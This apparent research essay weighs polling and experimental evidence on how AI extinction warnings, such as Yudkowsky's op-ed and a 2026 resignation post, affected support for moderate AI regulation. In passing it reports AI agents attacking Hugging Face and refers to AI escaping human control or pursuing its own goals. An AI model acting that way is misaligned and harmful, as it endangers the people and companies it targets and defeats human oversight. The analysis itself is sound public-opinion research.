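YouGov's question about regulating industries provides the best evidence on moderate measures. In early February 2023, about seven weeks before the op-ed, YouGov asked adult citizens whether AI and other industries should be more regulated, less regulated or left alone. For AI, 33% said much more regulated and 25% said somewhat more. When YouGov asked again in September 2024, the figures were 49% and 23%. These rounded figures give a total increase of 14 points, but YouGov reports 15, which suggests that they slightly understate it.

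YouGov also asked about 39 other industries, and opinion on most of them hardly moved. Support for more regulation rose by 8 points for grocery shops and fell by 11 for professional sports. AI went from behind the pharmaceutical industry to the top of the list for more regulation. This rough comparison suggests that Americans had not just become keener on regulation in general, but it can't separate the effect of the op-ed from that of everything else that happened to AI over those 19 months.

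"More regulated" is also a vague measure. Someone who wants a reporting rule and someone who wants to shut down every large datacentre can both choose "much more". The entire net increase was in "much more" answers, so some of it may reflect growing support for maximalist policies.

The increase probably happened early. In late August 2023, YouGov asked about AI alone, in slightly different words, and 78% wanted more regulation, compared with 75% this spring. If the change in wording made little difference, the whole rise happened within about six months of February 2023, at roughly the same time as the jump in Pew's series.

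This is hard to reconcile with the Data for Progress polls, in which support for a federal AI agency was 62% both on 24 March 2023 and that September. Opinion may have shifted in February and March, when people were trying ChatGPT and OpenAI released GPT-4, in which case the op-ed came too late to have caused the shift. Alternatively, people may have come to want more regulation in general without becoming more willing to back a particular agency. The op-ed could then have contributed to this general desire, but it would have done little for the kind of measure a legislature can pass.

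The two Harris polls for MITRE show a similar pattern. Datanami (2023) reported that 82% of Americans in the November 2022 poll wanted government to regulate AI to protect consumers. In July 2023, support ranged from 78% among the youngest adults to 90% among baby boomers, so the overall figure must have been within 8 points of the earlier one. Support was already high enough that it had little room to grow. Demand for more investment in assurance rose by 11 points, while the share who thought today's AI was safe and secure fell by 9 points to 39%. However, the assurance question was about what industry should do, and assurance is a moderate measure only if a law requires it.

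Quinnipiac University (2026) asked whether the government is doing enough to regulate AI. The share answering no rose from 69% in April 2025 to 74% in March 2026, but the question was first asked two years after the op-ed, so the results can't be used to measure the op-ed's effect.

These results count against the idea that the op-ed turned the public off regulation. It could have done serious damage only if support would otherwise have risen much more than it did. The results are weaker evidence that the op-ed made moderate regulation look more reasonable by contrast. Support rose when that effect should have been at work, but it would also have risen if ChatGPT had simply unsettled people.

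### Republicans and Democrats

A national figure could hide a backlash in one party. Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator (2023), a research group at Vanderbilt University, asked about a federal AI agency in September 2023, eight months after Monmouth. Voice of the People's *Artificial Intelligence* gives party figures from two other polls, one by The Economist and YouGov and one by the University of Massachusetts Amherst. With the polls above, they give this picture:

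| Date | Pollster | Measure | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | Monmouth University | Federal agency like the FDA | 36% | 70% |
| May 2023 | The Economist/YouGov | Some or heavy regulation | 73% | 79% |
| July 2023 | MITRE | National effort to make AI safe | 82% | 87% |
| September 2023 | Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator | Federal agency | 54% | 76% |
| September 2024 | YouGov | More regulation | 65% | 80% |
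| April 2025 | University of Massachusetts Amherst | Strict regulation | 54% | 66% |

The wording changes from row to row, so the table does not show a trend. The two questions about an agency are the most similar. Republican support was 18 points higher in Vanderbilt's poll than in Monmouth's, while Democratic support was only 6 points higher. But Monmouth's question compared the agency to the FDA, which may put off Republicans in particular, and Vanderbilt's did not. Vanderbilt's results also have no category for people who were unsure. A survey of local officials also found Republicans becoming more favourable to regulation between 2022 and 2023.

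There is no sign that Republicans abandoned regulation after the op-ed. The two parties are still close on regulating AI by the standards of American politics. In YouGov's September 2024 poll, the gap was 15 points on AI, compared with 61 on firearms. The February 2023 baseline is less informative. YouGov's article on that poll (2023) named three industries that Republicans were keener than Democrats to regulate, and AI was not among them. The gap may have grown or shrunk since then.

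Fear of extinction from AI may be becoming more common among Democrats than Republicans. In May 2023, Trump voters were more likely than Biden voters to see AI as a threat to humanity. In a later YouGov survey, 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. That question was about technology in general, so this is only weak evidence of a shift.

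### How much of this could the op-ed explain?

In the earlier example, an op-ed that moved one adult in twenty by ten points raised national support for licensing by half a point. Suppose a pollster wants an 80% chance of detecting that rise, using the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and that support is near 50%. The number of respondents needed in each wave is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.005² ≈ 157,000.

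The 1.96 comes from the significance threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detecting a real change. Pew's latest sample was 3,488, and even YouGov's much larger poll of April 2023 had less than a seventh of the necessary number. Two polls the size of Pew's could reliably detect changes of about 3.4 points or more, so an op-ed that moved its readers by ten points would have to reach a third of adults for the polls to reliably detect its effect. Weighting samples to make them representative raises these requirements further.

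By the same arithmetic, the op-ed's direct effect on its readers can have been only a small part of the shift in 2023. If reading it made people ten points more likely to be concerned, it could not have produced Pew's 14-point jump even if every adult in the country had read it. Even if it had converted every reader from unconcerned to concerned, about one adult in seven would have needed to read it. It could have had a larger indirect effect, for instance by making other people more willing to talk about extinction, but a poll can't measure that.

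The 5% and the ten points are invented for the example, but the conclusion holds for a wide range of values. Even if the op-ed reached twice as many people, a survey would still need about 39,000 respondents in each wave to detect its effect.

### A warning that reached far more people

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, weeks after reports that AI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In a post, he accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, reported that the post had more than 100 million views within days. Jan Leike's post making a similar complaint when he left OpenAI in 2024 had 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's post about resigning from Anthropic in February 2026 had about 1 million.

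The view count overstates how many American adults saw the post, since people can see a post several times and many viewers live outside the United States. If the post reached a tenth of American adults and made each of them ten points more likely to support a measure, national support would rise by one point, and detecting that would take polls of about 39,000 people each before and after. But news coverage may have spread the post to many more people. If half of adults heard about it and responded as strongly, national support would rise by five points, and two polls of about 1,600 people each would be enough. Coxon's post could therefore have had an effect large enough for ordinary polls to detect, which was never likely for the op-ed.

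Several pollsters have recent baselines. Between 29 May and 3 June, a poll of 3,008 registered voters for the magazine The Argument found that 27% thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct. Jain (2026) pointed out in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. This seems inconsistent with Elmore's claim that Americans now rank AI danger above abortion and guns, though the two may rest on different measures. If the post raised the issue's salience, the 6% should be the first figure to rise.

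YouGov's 45% on extinction and 75% on regulation date from this spring, and Pew's 52% from late June. These polls preceded the July attack on Hugging Face, so a higher number this autumn could be due to the attack, Coxon's resignation, or both. The Existential Risk Observatory's 34% in August is a better baseline because it falls between the two events. However, with 300 people per wave, its survey could reliably detect only changes of about 11 points or more.

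There are other confounders. In July, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. Lichtenberg thinks Coxon's timing mattered more than his argument, because the public had turned against datacentres in February and March. He cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 64% said building them rapidly was not a good thing and 77% worried about rising electricity prices. A voter who is angry about a power bill may become more receptive to a warning about extinction, or may support regulation without believing the warning.

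Lichtenberg also discusses what the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade. People find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, and by repeating it they make it seem more plausible to others. This can happen with true claims as well as false ones. If it happened here, we can infer little from 100 million views about how many people Coxon persuaded, and a poll taken during the excitement could overstate the lasting effect.

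Politicians' reactions are easier to connect to the post. According to Lichtenberg, Republican senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell" within about 48 hours. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour MP proposed banning "out-of-control" model development.

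## Experiments in which people read or watch warnings of extinction

Johanna Roniger, then a master's student at Oxford, avoided the confounders of 2023 by randomly assigning 1,200 Americans to four groups. A control group read nothing, and the other three each read a different article about AI that she had written. In all three articles, she explained that AI was advancing fast and that future systems could cause a catastrophe, either because someone misused them or because they escaped human control. The fearful article covered only these risks, the hopeful one stressed promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed one moved from fear to hope.

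Participants then reported how they felt and answered questions about risk and policy. Roniger took two of the policy questions, one about an AI agency like the FDA and one about a six-month pause, from Elsey and Moss's April 2023 poll for Rethink Priorities. She therefore measured the same people's support for a moderate measure and for a temporary halt.

Her fearful article was milder than a maximalist message. She wrote that a catastrophe could happen, whereas Yudkowsky wrote that one will happen unless governments stop it, and she did not demand a shutdown. Her experiment can show whether frightening people about AI turns them against moderate regulation, but not whether a shutdown demand makes regulation look reasonable by contrast.

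### What the articles changed

The fearful article raised perceived risk the most, followed by the mixed one and then the hopeful one. Among the fearful article's readers, 9% rated the risk of extinction 7 on a scale from 1 (extremely low) to 7 (extremely high), compared with 2% of the control group. If the groups were equal in size, that is about 27 people compared with 6. The share of the fearful article's readers who answered 1 was a third of the control group's. The groups differed in the same way when Roniger asked how likely extinction was within five or ten years.

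All three articles raised support for a federal agency above the control group's level. Average support was highest among readers of the hopeful article, but the differences among the three were not statistically significant. The fearful article raised support for a six-month pause more than the others did. Women and older people were also more likely to support a pause.

The lack of a significant difference on the agency does not mean that the articles worked equally well. With about 300 people in each group, Roniger had an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two articles only if it was at least

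(1.96 + 0.84) × √(2/300) ≈ 0.23 standard deviations.

A standard deviation measures how widely answers spread around their average. If it were 1.5 points on a seven-point scale, she could easily have missed a difference of up to a third of a point. Fear may be somewhat better or worse than hope at winning support for an agency, but a very large difference is unlikely.

The fearful article did not cause a backlash against the agency, which is reassuring for people who want moderate measures. This doesn't give them a reason to prefer frightening messages, though, because Roniger got at least as much support by telling people about the same dangers and what others were doing to reduce them. The fearful article had a clearer advantage in winning support for the pause. This matches Elsey and Moss's poll, where belief in extinction was more reliably associated with support for a pause than with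 support for regulation.

Roniger also asked whether people intended to read more about AI risk or start a conversation about it within six months. The fearful and hopeful articles both slightly increased these intentions. Other researchers doubt that warnings of extinction move people to act at all. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that reminders of death make people defensive, and so they dismiss the message. Existential risk came last in their message test. In March 2026, Social Change Lab, a research group, ran a randomised trial of willingness to act with 3,467 British adults. Existential risk came last there too, with 14 points out of 100, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*.

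Most of Roniger's readers probably did not react defensively, since that should have led more of them to call the risk extremely low, and far fewer did. Some may still have dismissed the risk while a larger number became alarmed. The findings are also compatible, because a person can believe a warning and support a law without wanting to campaign for it.

### Fear, credibility and faith in regulation

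Roniger attributes the results to several reactions to the articles, some of which had opposite effects. Fear raised both perceived risk and support for regulation, but readers found the fearful article less credible, which limited its effect. The hopeful article frightened readers less, but they found it more credible and came away more confident that regulation would work. Fear increased support for the pause, while hope reduced it.

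In a mediation analysis, researchers estimate how much an article changes a reaction (*a*) and how much support changes with each point of that reaction among people who read the same article (*b*). That reaction's contribution is *a* × *b*, and the contributions of different reactions can be added together.

Some invented numbers show how two articles could reach the same result by different routes. Suppose that, compared with the hopeful article, the fearful one raises fear by 1 point and lowers both credibility and faith in regulation by half a point. Suppose also that each point of fear or credibility adds 0.3 points of support, and each point of faith in regulation adds 0.4. The difference in support is then

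(1 × 0.3) − (0.5 × 0.3) − (0.5 × 0.4) = −0.05,

which is almost nothing, even though readers reacted to the two articles very differently.

The evidence for *b* is the weakest. Roniger assigned the articles at random, so he could attribute differences in fear to the articles. But fear was not randomly assigned among people who read the same article. Those who already wanted regulation may have been easier to frighten, or readier to believe what they read, and the analysis would then exaggerate how much fear or credibility matters. A proper test of the explanation would vary credibility directly, for example by giving the same warning with and without evidence.

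If the explanation is right, a maximalist message may be even less credible than Roniger's article, because "will kill everyone" is a stronger claim than "could cause a catastrophe". The op-ed also gave readers little reason to think ordinary regulation would work, since Yudkowsky argued that anything short of a shutdown would fail. Credibility can change with events, though. In Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), focus groups found warnings about future risks more believable after hearing about the attack on Hugging Face.

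Roniger also acknowledged that she had used only one article for each tone. When a reader suggested that something besides emotion might explain the results, she agreed that the articles differed in other ways. She thought she had tested too many things without firm hypotheses. She had struggled to choose among statistical methods and wanted people to interpret the results cautiously. It was her first study of this kind, and no journal had reviewed it when she described the results.

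When a study tests many outcomes, some will look significant by luck. If a researcher runs 20 independent tests and none of the effects is real, the chance that at least one passes the usual 5% threshold is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The effect on perceived risk is less likely to be a fluke because it appeared on several questions, although people who answer high on one of those questions will tend to answer high on the others.

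Seeing more risk from AI also does not always lead people to support regulation. Roniger noted that Republicans already saw more risk from AI but were less supportive of regulating it. Frightening them further may do little if they distrust the government.

### A larger experiment without extinction

A larger experiment on warnings about AI, published in *Science Communication* in 2025, helps show whether the idea of extinction caused Roniger's results. The researchers surveyed 3,165 Americans in May 2024, after preregistering their hypotheses. One group read a 426-word mock news article about AI's benefits, another read a 405-word article about its risks, and a control group read only a short definition of AI. The article about risks covered topics such as jobs, health care, public safety and education.

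People who read about the risks rated federal regulation 0.21 points more important on a seven-point scale than the control group did. The article about benefits did not significantly change that rating. An article about familiar harms can also raise support for regulation, so the increase in Roniger's experiment may have had little to do with extinction.

The critical article had a larger effect on support for developing AI further, which fell by 0.67 points. The researchers report the same pair of effects, to two decimal places, for whether AI's benefits outweigh its risks. This could be a coincidence or a copying error, so the 0.67 should be treated with some caution. If it is right, reading about risks reduced support for developing AI about three times as much as it increased support for regulation, perhaps partly because regulation was already popular and support for it had less room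 to rise.

The researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but they could not apply this rule to the control group, which had no article to read. The remaining readers were therefore probably more patient, or more interested in AI, than the control group, which weakens the comparison between them. This is less of a problem when comparing the two articles with each other, since the rule applied to both sets of readers. Only the article about risks changed views on regulation.

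The length of a warning seems to matter too. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) tested one-sentence messages, including a warning that AI could end humanity. Among people who saw that warning, 55% supported developing AI, compared with 58% of those who saw no message. Many people encountered Yudkowsky's op-ed only as a headline or a post, so its effect on them may have been closer to this three-point difference than to the effect of a full article.

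### Fifty people who read the op-ed

In April 2023, the Existential Risk Observatory recruited 350 Americans through Prolific and gave each group of 50 one of seven news items, including Yudkowsky's op-ed. It questioned everyone before and after. This pre-post design had no control group that answered the questions twice without seeing a warning in between.

People estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century and rated their concern from 0 to 10. The average changes were:

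| News item | Extinction estimate (points) | Concern (0–10) |
|---|---|---|
| TIME, Yudkowsky's op-ed | +11 | +1.3 |
| CNN, Stuart Russell on a pause | +9 | +1.5 |
| CNBC, Gary Marcus on a pause | +9 | +1.3 |
| The Economist, on AI going rogue | +8 | +1.5 |
| Fox News, video on the White House's response | +8 | +0.7 |
| TIME, Barten and Yampolskiy | +4 | +1.3 |
| Fox News, article on an AI "godfather" | +4 | +0.9 |

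The op-ed raised the average estimate of extinction risk the most, but its effect on concern was typical. Its larger effect on the estimate may be due to chance. In a group of 50, one person who moves from 5% to 80% raises the average by 1.5 points, so a few such people could account for the difference.

The Existential Risk Observatory's *Unveiling the American Public Opinion on AI Moratorium* reports that, across the items, the share who said AI laboratories should pause for six months rose from 24% to 39%. The share who wanted the government to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act rose from 22% to 35%. Support increased for the op-ed and every other item not from Fox News. The op-ed's readers also became more inclined to vote in a referendum on a pause, by 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10, which tied with the CNN audience for the largest increase.

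This is the closest any of these studies comes to testing contrast. A six-month pause is much milder than a permanent shutdown, though still not a moderate measure. Yudkowsky's op-ed told readers that such a pause was inadequate, but reading it did not lower their support for one. Support was highest, however, among the groups that watched the CNN and CNBC items, in which Russell and Marcus argued directly for a pause. In each of those groups, 54% then said that laboratories should pause. This is weak evidence that asking for the milder measure works better than asking for something more extreme, because each group had only 50 people and the groups may have started with different levels of support.

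The rise from 24% to 39% is too large to be sampling error, but the sample was probably unrepresentative. A commenter pointed out that Prolific's users are, before any weighting, quite liberal and educated, and that 74% of them had voted for Biden over Trump. The Observatory replied that its sample was large enough for effects of this size, but a bigger sample from Prolific would have the same political tilt.

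The starting figure of 24% is also much lower than in YouGov's polls from the same month, in which about 60% supported a pause. The Observatory let people answer "maybe", and 37% did so before reading anything. Much of the support that YouGov recorded may have been equally tentative. If so, a single news item could change it more easily.

The Observatory had run a similar study in December 2022 with 500 Americans and Dutch people. Their average estimate of the chance of extinction rose from 13.5% to 20.3% after they read or watched a warning. The researchers did not check how long the change lasted, but cited earlier work suggesting that about half of such effects persist.

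### The Harvard book talk

On 11 March 2026, Soares spoke at Harvard for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising objections he had gathered from colleagues and AI safety researchers. The audience asked questions afterwards. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of 89 people who completed a survey both before and after the event.

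The survey asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of human power, if companies proceeded largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from 50% to 70%, but this overstates the change, because people chose from seven wide bands and the median moved from the middle of one band to the middle of the next. The average rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people chose the same band both times.

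Newcomers changed their minds more often than people who knew the subject:

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Gave a higher estimate | Gave a lower estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been better able to follow the objections, but they call this tentative because only two of the ten experts changed their answers. They also asked about familiarity only after the event. Some people who had just changed their minds may have underestimated how much they had known beforehand, which would exaggerate the link between knowing less and changing one's mind.

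The audience was unusually worried about AI before Soares spoke. The median attendee put the risk at about 50%, while AI researchers answering a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5%. The share who agreed with the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement was already 93% and rose to 96% after his talk, while the share who strongly agreed rose from 73% to 85%. People who choose to spend an evening on a book with this title are probably more open to its argument than the public is, and a senator who hears the same argument from a lobbyist may react quite differently.

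Another 40 people answered only the first survey. If some of them skipped the second because the talk did not convince them, the results from the 89 who answered both would overstate the average rise. If none of the 40 changed their minds, the average rise across all 129 would be 6.4 × 89/129, or about 4.4 points.

Kestin and Soares's survey supports Soares's claim that speaking frankly about extinction can persuade listeners, at least willing ones. But they did not ask about any policy, so the survey provides no direct evidence on whether those listeners become more likely to support a reporting rule.

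### What a comparison group removes

In both pre-post studies, people answered the same question before and after a warning, so many would have guessed what answer the researchers hoped for. Some may have given it to be polite or to show that they had been paying attention. At Harvard, they had also just spent an hour in a room with the author, although the survey was anonymous.

A comparison group lets researchers subtract some of this. Suppose the Observatory had given another group an unrelated article and asked them twice about a pause, and their support had risen by 6 points. Then only 9 points of the 15-point rise after the warnings could be due to the warnings' content. The Observatory had no such group, so nobody knows how much its support would have risen.

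Asking people whether they have changed their minds gives even weaker evidence. In a pilot described in *Effective AI Outreach*, people spent an average of three minutes on material about catastrophic risks. Afterwards, 80% said they had become more supportive of federal AI regulation. They had to remember what they had thought before, and "more supportive" was plainly the answer that suited the material.

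*If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* measured concern among 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia before and after they read one of several stories about AI risks. Concern rose after every story, perhaps partly because participants wanted to please the researchers. It rose more after stories about individual victims than after statistical ones. That difference is harder to attribute to a wish to please, because readers of both kinds of story were under the same pressure. This reasoning holds only if the stories were assigned at random.

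The same reasoning applies to Roniger's experiment. Random assignment made her groups comparable, but the control group read nothing, so only the other three groups had an article from which to guess her purpose. Comparisons among those three are safer because everyone in them read an article. The evidence that the fearful article had a larger effect on perceived risk and support for a pause is therefore stronger than the evidence that all three articles increased support for an agency. The *Science Communication* experiment gives the agency finding some backing. Only one of its two articles raised support for regulation, which suggests that reading an article is not enough by itself to raise it.

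### Testing contrast and association directly

Neuroscience News describes the largest set of experiments on extinction warnings, which had 10,800 participants and tested whether such warnings distract people from AI's present harms. A researcher could test whether the op-ed helped or hurt a moderate measure by randomly assigning people to three groups. All three would read a senator's case for a reporting rule, but one group would read the op-ed first and another would first read a neutral article about AI. Everyone would then say whether they supported the rule, how extreme they thought it was, and whether they trusted the senator.

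Contrast should raise support for the rule among people who read the op-ed, and association should lower it. The neutral article would show whether reading anything about AI beforehand had the same effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference in support, the researcher would need about 1,600 people in each group, more than five times as many as Roniger had.

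## Whether extinction headlines draw attention away from present harms

Maximalist messages could weaken moderate measures by drawing attention away from the problems those measures address, even if no one turns against the measures themselves. Researchers call this the distraction hypothesis. Many moderate measures deal with harms that AI already causes, such as biased hiring software, misinformation and lost jobs. If people can worry only so much about AI and extinction headlines take up that worry, fewer people will press for audits of hiring software, and legislators will feel less need to require them. This could happen even if the warnings draw more attention to AI as a whole.

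Several prominent critics argued in 2023 that extinction warnings draw attention away from present harms. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru and her co-authors answered the pause letter with a statement that asked people to concentrate on concrete, short-term risks instead (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, *Setting the AI Agenda*, 2024). Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, complained in June that a ghost story was hijacking attention from the problem regulation needs to solve. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, said that putting hypothetical harms first diverts money and legislators' time. *Nature* ran an editorial against "fearmongering narratives about existential risks", which *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes.

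*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, examines one version of the argument, in which talk of extinction distracts people from present harms by feeding hype and investment. For that to be true, hype must have grown, the talk must have caused the growth, and the growth must have taken attention from present harms. The second condition is doubtful, because ChatGPT could have caused both the investment and the fear of AI.

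### Three experiments with 10,800 people

Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, used three preregistered experiments to test the part of the hypothesis that concerns public opinion. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, reports the experiments. The researchers used Prolific to recruit 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. The samples were balanced for gender and ideology, and nobody took part twice.

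In each study, one group saw five headlines and their opening lines about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group saw five about present harms, a third saw five about benefits, and a control group saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in topic but not in tone or political slant.

Study 1 asked how likely it was that AI would cause, or be capable of causing, various harms and benefits. Hoes and Gilardi came to think that this "capability" question mixed up likelihood and impact. In Study 2 they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. Study 3 included all three questions. Because they had registered 69 hypotheses, they also report p-values adjusted for multiple testing. The extinction headlines had these effects:

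| What people rated | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| Capability to cause existential harm | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| Capability to cause existential harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability to cause present harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability to cause present harms | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
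| Capability to cause present harms | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of present harms | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made AI seem more capable of catastrophe, so people must have absorbed them. Yet six of the seven estimates of their effect on worry about present harms are positive, whereas the distraction hypothesis predicts negative effects. Only one of the six is statistically significant after adjustment. The safest reading is that extinction headlines left worry about present harms roughly unchanged.

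The exception is the rated impact of present harms in Study 2, which fell by 0.42 points, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. But people also rated those harms 0.36 points more likely. For someone who began at 7 on both scales, the product of the two ratings would fall from 49 to about 48, so their overall concern would barely change.

Study 3 did not repeat the fall. Its estimate was a rise of 0.11 points with an unadjusted p-value of 0.45, which corresponds to an estimate 0.76 standard errors from zero. The 95% confidence interval is therefore about

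0.11 ± 1.96 × (0.11/0.76) ≈ 0.11 ± 0.28 points.

The headlines could have lowered the rating by nearly 0.2 points on a ten-point scale, but probably not by more. The same calculation gives a similar limit for likelihood.

Still, if both studies measured the same effect, their results on impact would differ this much by chance only about once in a hundred times. Half of Study 2's participants were British, and each person rated one randomly chosen harm of each kind, whereas Study 3's participants were all American and rated every harm. Either difference might matter, so a small distraction effect in some audiences remains possible.

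Hoes and Gilardi's other main finding is that people were more concerned about present harms to begin with. Participants thought AI was less capable of causing existential harm than present harms, and that existential harm was less likely. They rated the impact of both about equally, which is surprising because a catastrophe for humanity should rank above biased software. Perhaps they rated anything that sounded serious highly, or could not take the catastrophe seriously enough to imagine its effects.

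*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a reply to the article, objects that people can think extinction less likely without being less concerned about it. The objection is fair, particularly because the likelihood question covered only ten years. The order does match tests of campaign messages, such as Trippenbach and colleagues', in which concrete harms did better than extinction. But the reply also claims that extinction headlines clearly increased worry about present harms, and Study 3 doesn't support so strong a claim.

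### What the ratings leave open

Survey participants can rate both extinction and job losses as serious harms, but editors and senators have limited space and time and must choose between them. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments therefore provide good evidence about what people believe and much weaker evidence about what institutions do. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, likewise treats the finding as evidence against a simple effect on individuals, but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. On the other side, it cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

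The experiments also measured the effect of showing people five more headlines after a year of similar coverage. If the warnings of 2023 had already distracted the public, the control group would have been distracted too, and comparing the groups would not reveal it. Participants read the headlines and answered the questions in the same survey, so the results can't show what months of such coverage would do. The headlines were also about risk, and a demand to shut AI down might compete with moderate measures more directly because it offers people a different policy to support.

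Hoes and Gilardi asked about support for AI policies in Study 2 and about a petition for responsible AI development in Studies 1 and 2. Those answers would bear more directly on moderate measures, but the results in the article itself are for capability, likelihood and impact. No other team seems to have published a replication, although Study 3 was partly the researchers' own attempt to repeat their findings. Hoes was more cautious in a University of Zurich press release, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, than in the article's title. She said that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

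The reply quotes a response from Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist and prominent sceptic of claims about AI, who said that he had been wrong about distraction and had changed his mind more than a year before the article appeared. He thought that neither individuals nor the coalitions that lobby for policy had been distracted. In his view, campaigners for AI safety and for AI ethics had often benefited from each other's work since 2023, though they were generally unwilling to cooperate. This is one observer's judgement, but it goes against his earlier position.

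### How newspapers divided their space

News coverage did become more alarmed. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) reports that the share of articles containing language about danger rose from 37.7% before ChatGPT's release to 44.8% afterwards. Warnings in particular became three times as common. These included more mentions of "AI risks" and "AI dangers" that did not specify any, so the rise could reflect fear of extinction, fear of job losses or general unease. The comparison also divides coverage at November 2022, four months before the op-ed.

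Studies that separate the kinds of risk find that extinction took up little space. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, collected English-language news from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to find 16,312 articles that reported negative impacts of AI and to sort those impacts into categories:

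| Kind of risk | Share of articles |
|---|---|
| Societal, such as job losses and political deception | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related, such as privacy and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, such as over-reliance on AI | 14.2% |
| Content safety, such as child abuse material | 8.3% |
| Existential | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

These figures limit how much coverage of present harms the articles on existential risk could have displaced. Even if each had replaced an article about present harms, the loss would have been about one article in fourteen. The model missed some cases of existential risk, but it found at least 70% of those in a hand-checked sample, so the true share of such articles is unlikely to be much above a tenth. Some articles on existential risk also discussed present harms.

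However, the figures are averages over nearly three years, so they would not show whether extinction crowded out other risks for a few weeks in the spring of 2023. The researchers could not retrieve most of the articles they looked for, often because of paywalls, so their sample leans towards free outlets. A count also gives a front-page story the same weight as a paragraph on page 20.

In their Swedish study, Bruinsma and colleagues read 74 opinion pieces about AI from leading newspapers, published up to 25 October 2023. Of these, 31 made an argument about short-term risks, 11 made one about long-term or existential risks, and 32 had no central argument about risk. Both kinds of risk article became more common after ChatGPT's release, but the short-term kind grew faster. If the two kinds were competing for space on the opinion pages, articles about short-term risks such as bias were gaining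 more of it than articles about extinction.

Academics wrote almost all of the 11 long-term pieces, and one mathematician wrote four of them. Politicians and non-governmental organisations wrote none. (The author table lists 14 pieces by politicians but classifies only 12.) One of the researchers, Moa Johansson, had co-written a piece in the sample whose title translates as "Scaremongering about AI hides the real problems", so her colleagues classified that one. It appeared on 24 February 2023, so in Sweden, at least, people were complaining of distraction a month before Yudkowsky's op-ed, the most obvious target for that complaint, was published.

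Right-leaning and left-leaning outlets may warn their readers about different AI risks. In the 27-country study, existential risks appeared in 9.1% of articles from right-leaning outlets and 6.8% from left-leaning ones. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), by the same team, looked more closely at American news. In its category covering both dangerous capabilities and ordinary failures of AI systems, right-leaning outlets concentrated on extinction and loss of control, while left-leaning outlets wrote about unreliable systems and weak safeguards. If extinction headlines distract from present harms, the effect is therefore most likely among conservative readers. But discrimination and toxic content, including complaints that AI was biased against conservatives, also appeared in 36.1% of the right-leaning outlets' articles.

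### Legislators' time and funders' money

Legislators' attention matters more than newspapers' for the fate of a bill, and the best measurement comes from American states. Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating AI*, analysed every report they could find from a state committee on AI, 18 in all. Seventeen date from 2023 to 2025. They compared the risks in these reports with those in a database of research on AI risk:

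| Risk | State reports | Research literature |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxic content | 61% | 70% |
| Misinformation | 44% | 46% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 13% | 57% |
| AI pursuing its own goals against human ones | 0% | 48% |

After two years of warnings, none of the 18 committees' reports discussed the danger at the centre of Yudkowsky's op-ed, so the warnings can hardly have distracted the committees. They did neglect present harms, by discussing AI's benefits in much more depth than its risks. Eleven gave economic growth as a reason for studying AI. Campaigners for bias audits in state capitals were competing mainly with hopes for new jobs and cheaper public services.

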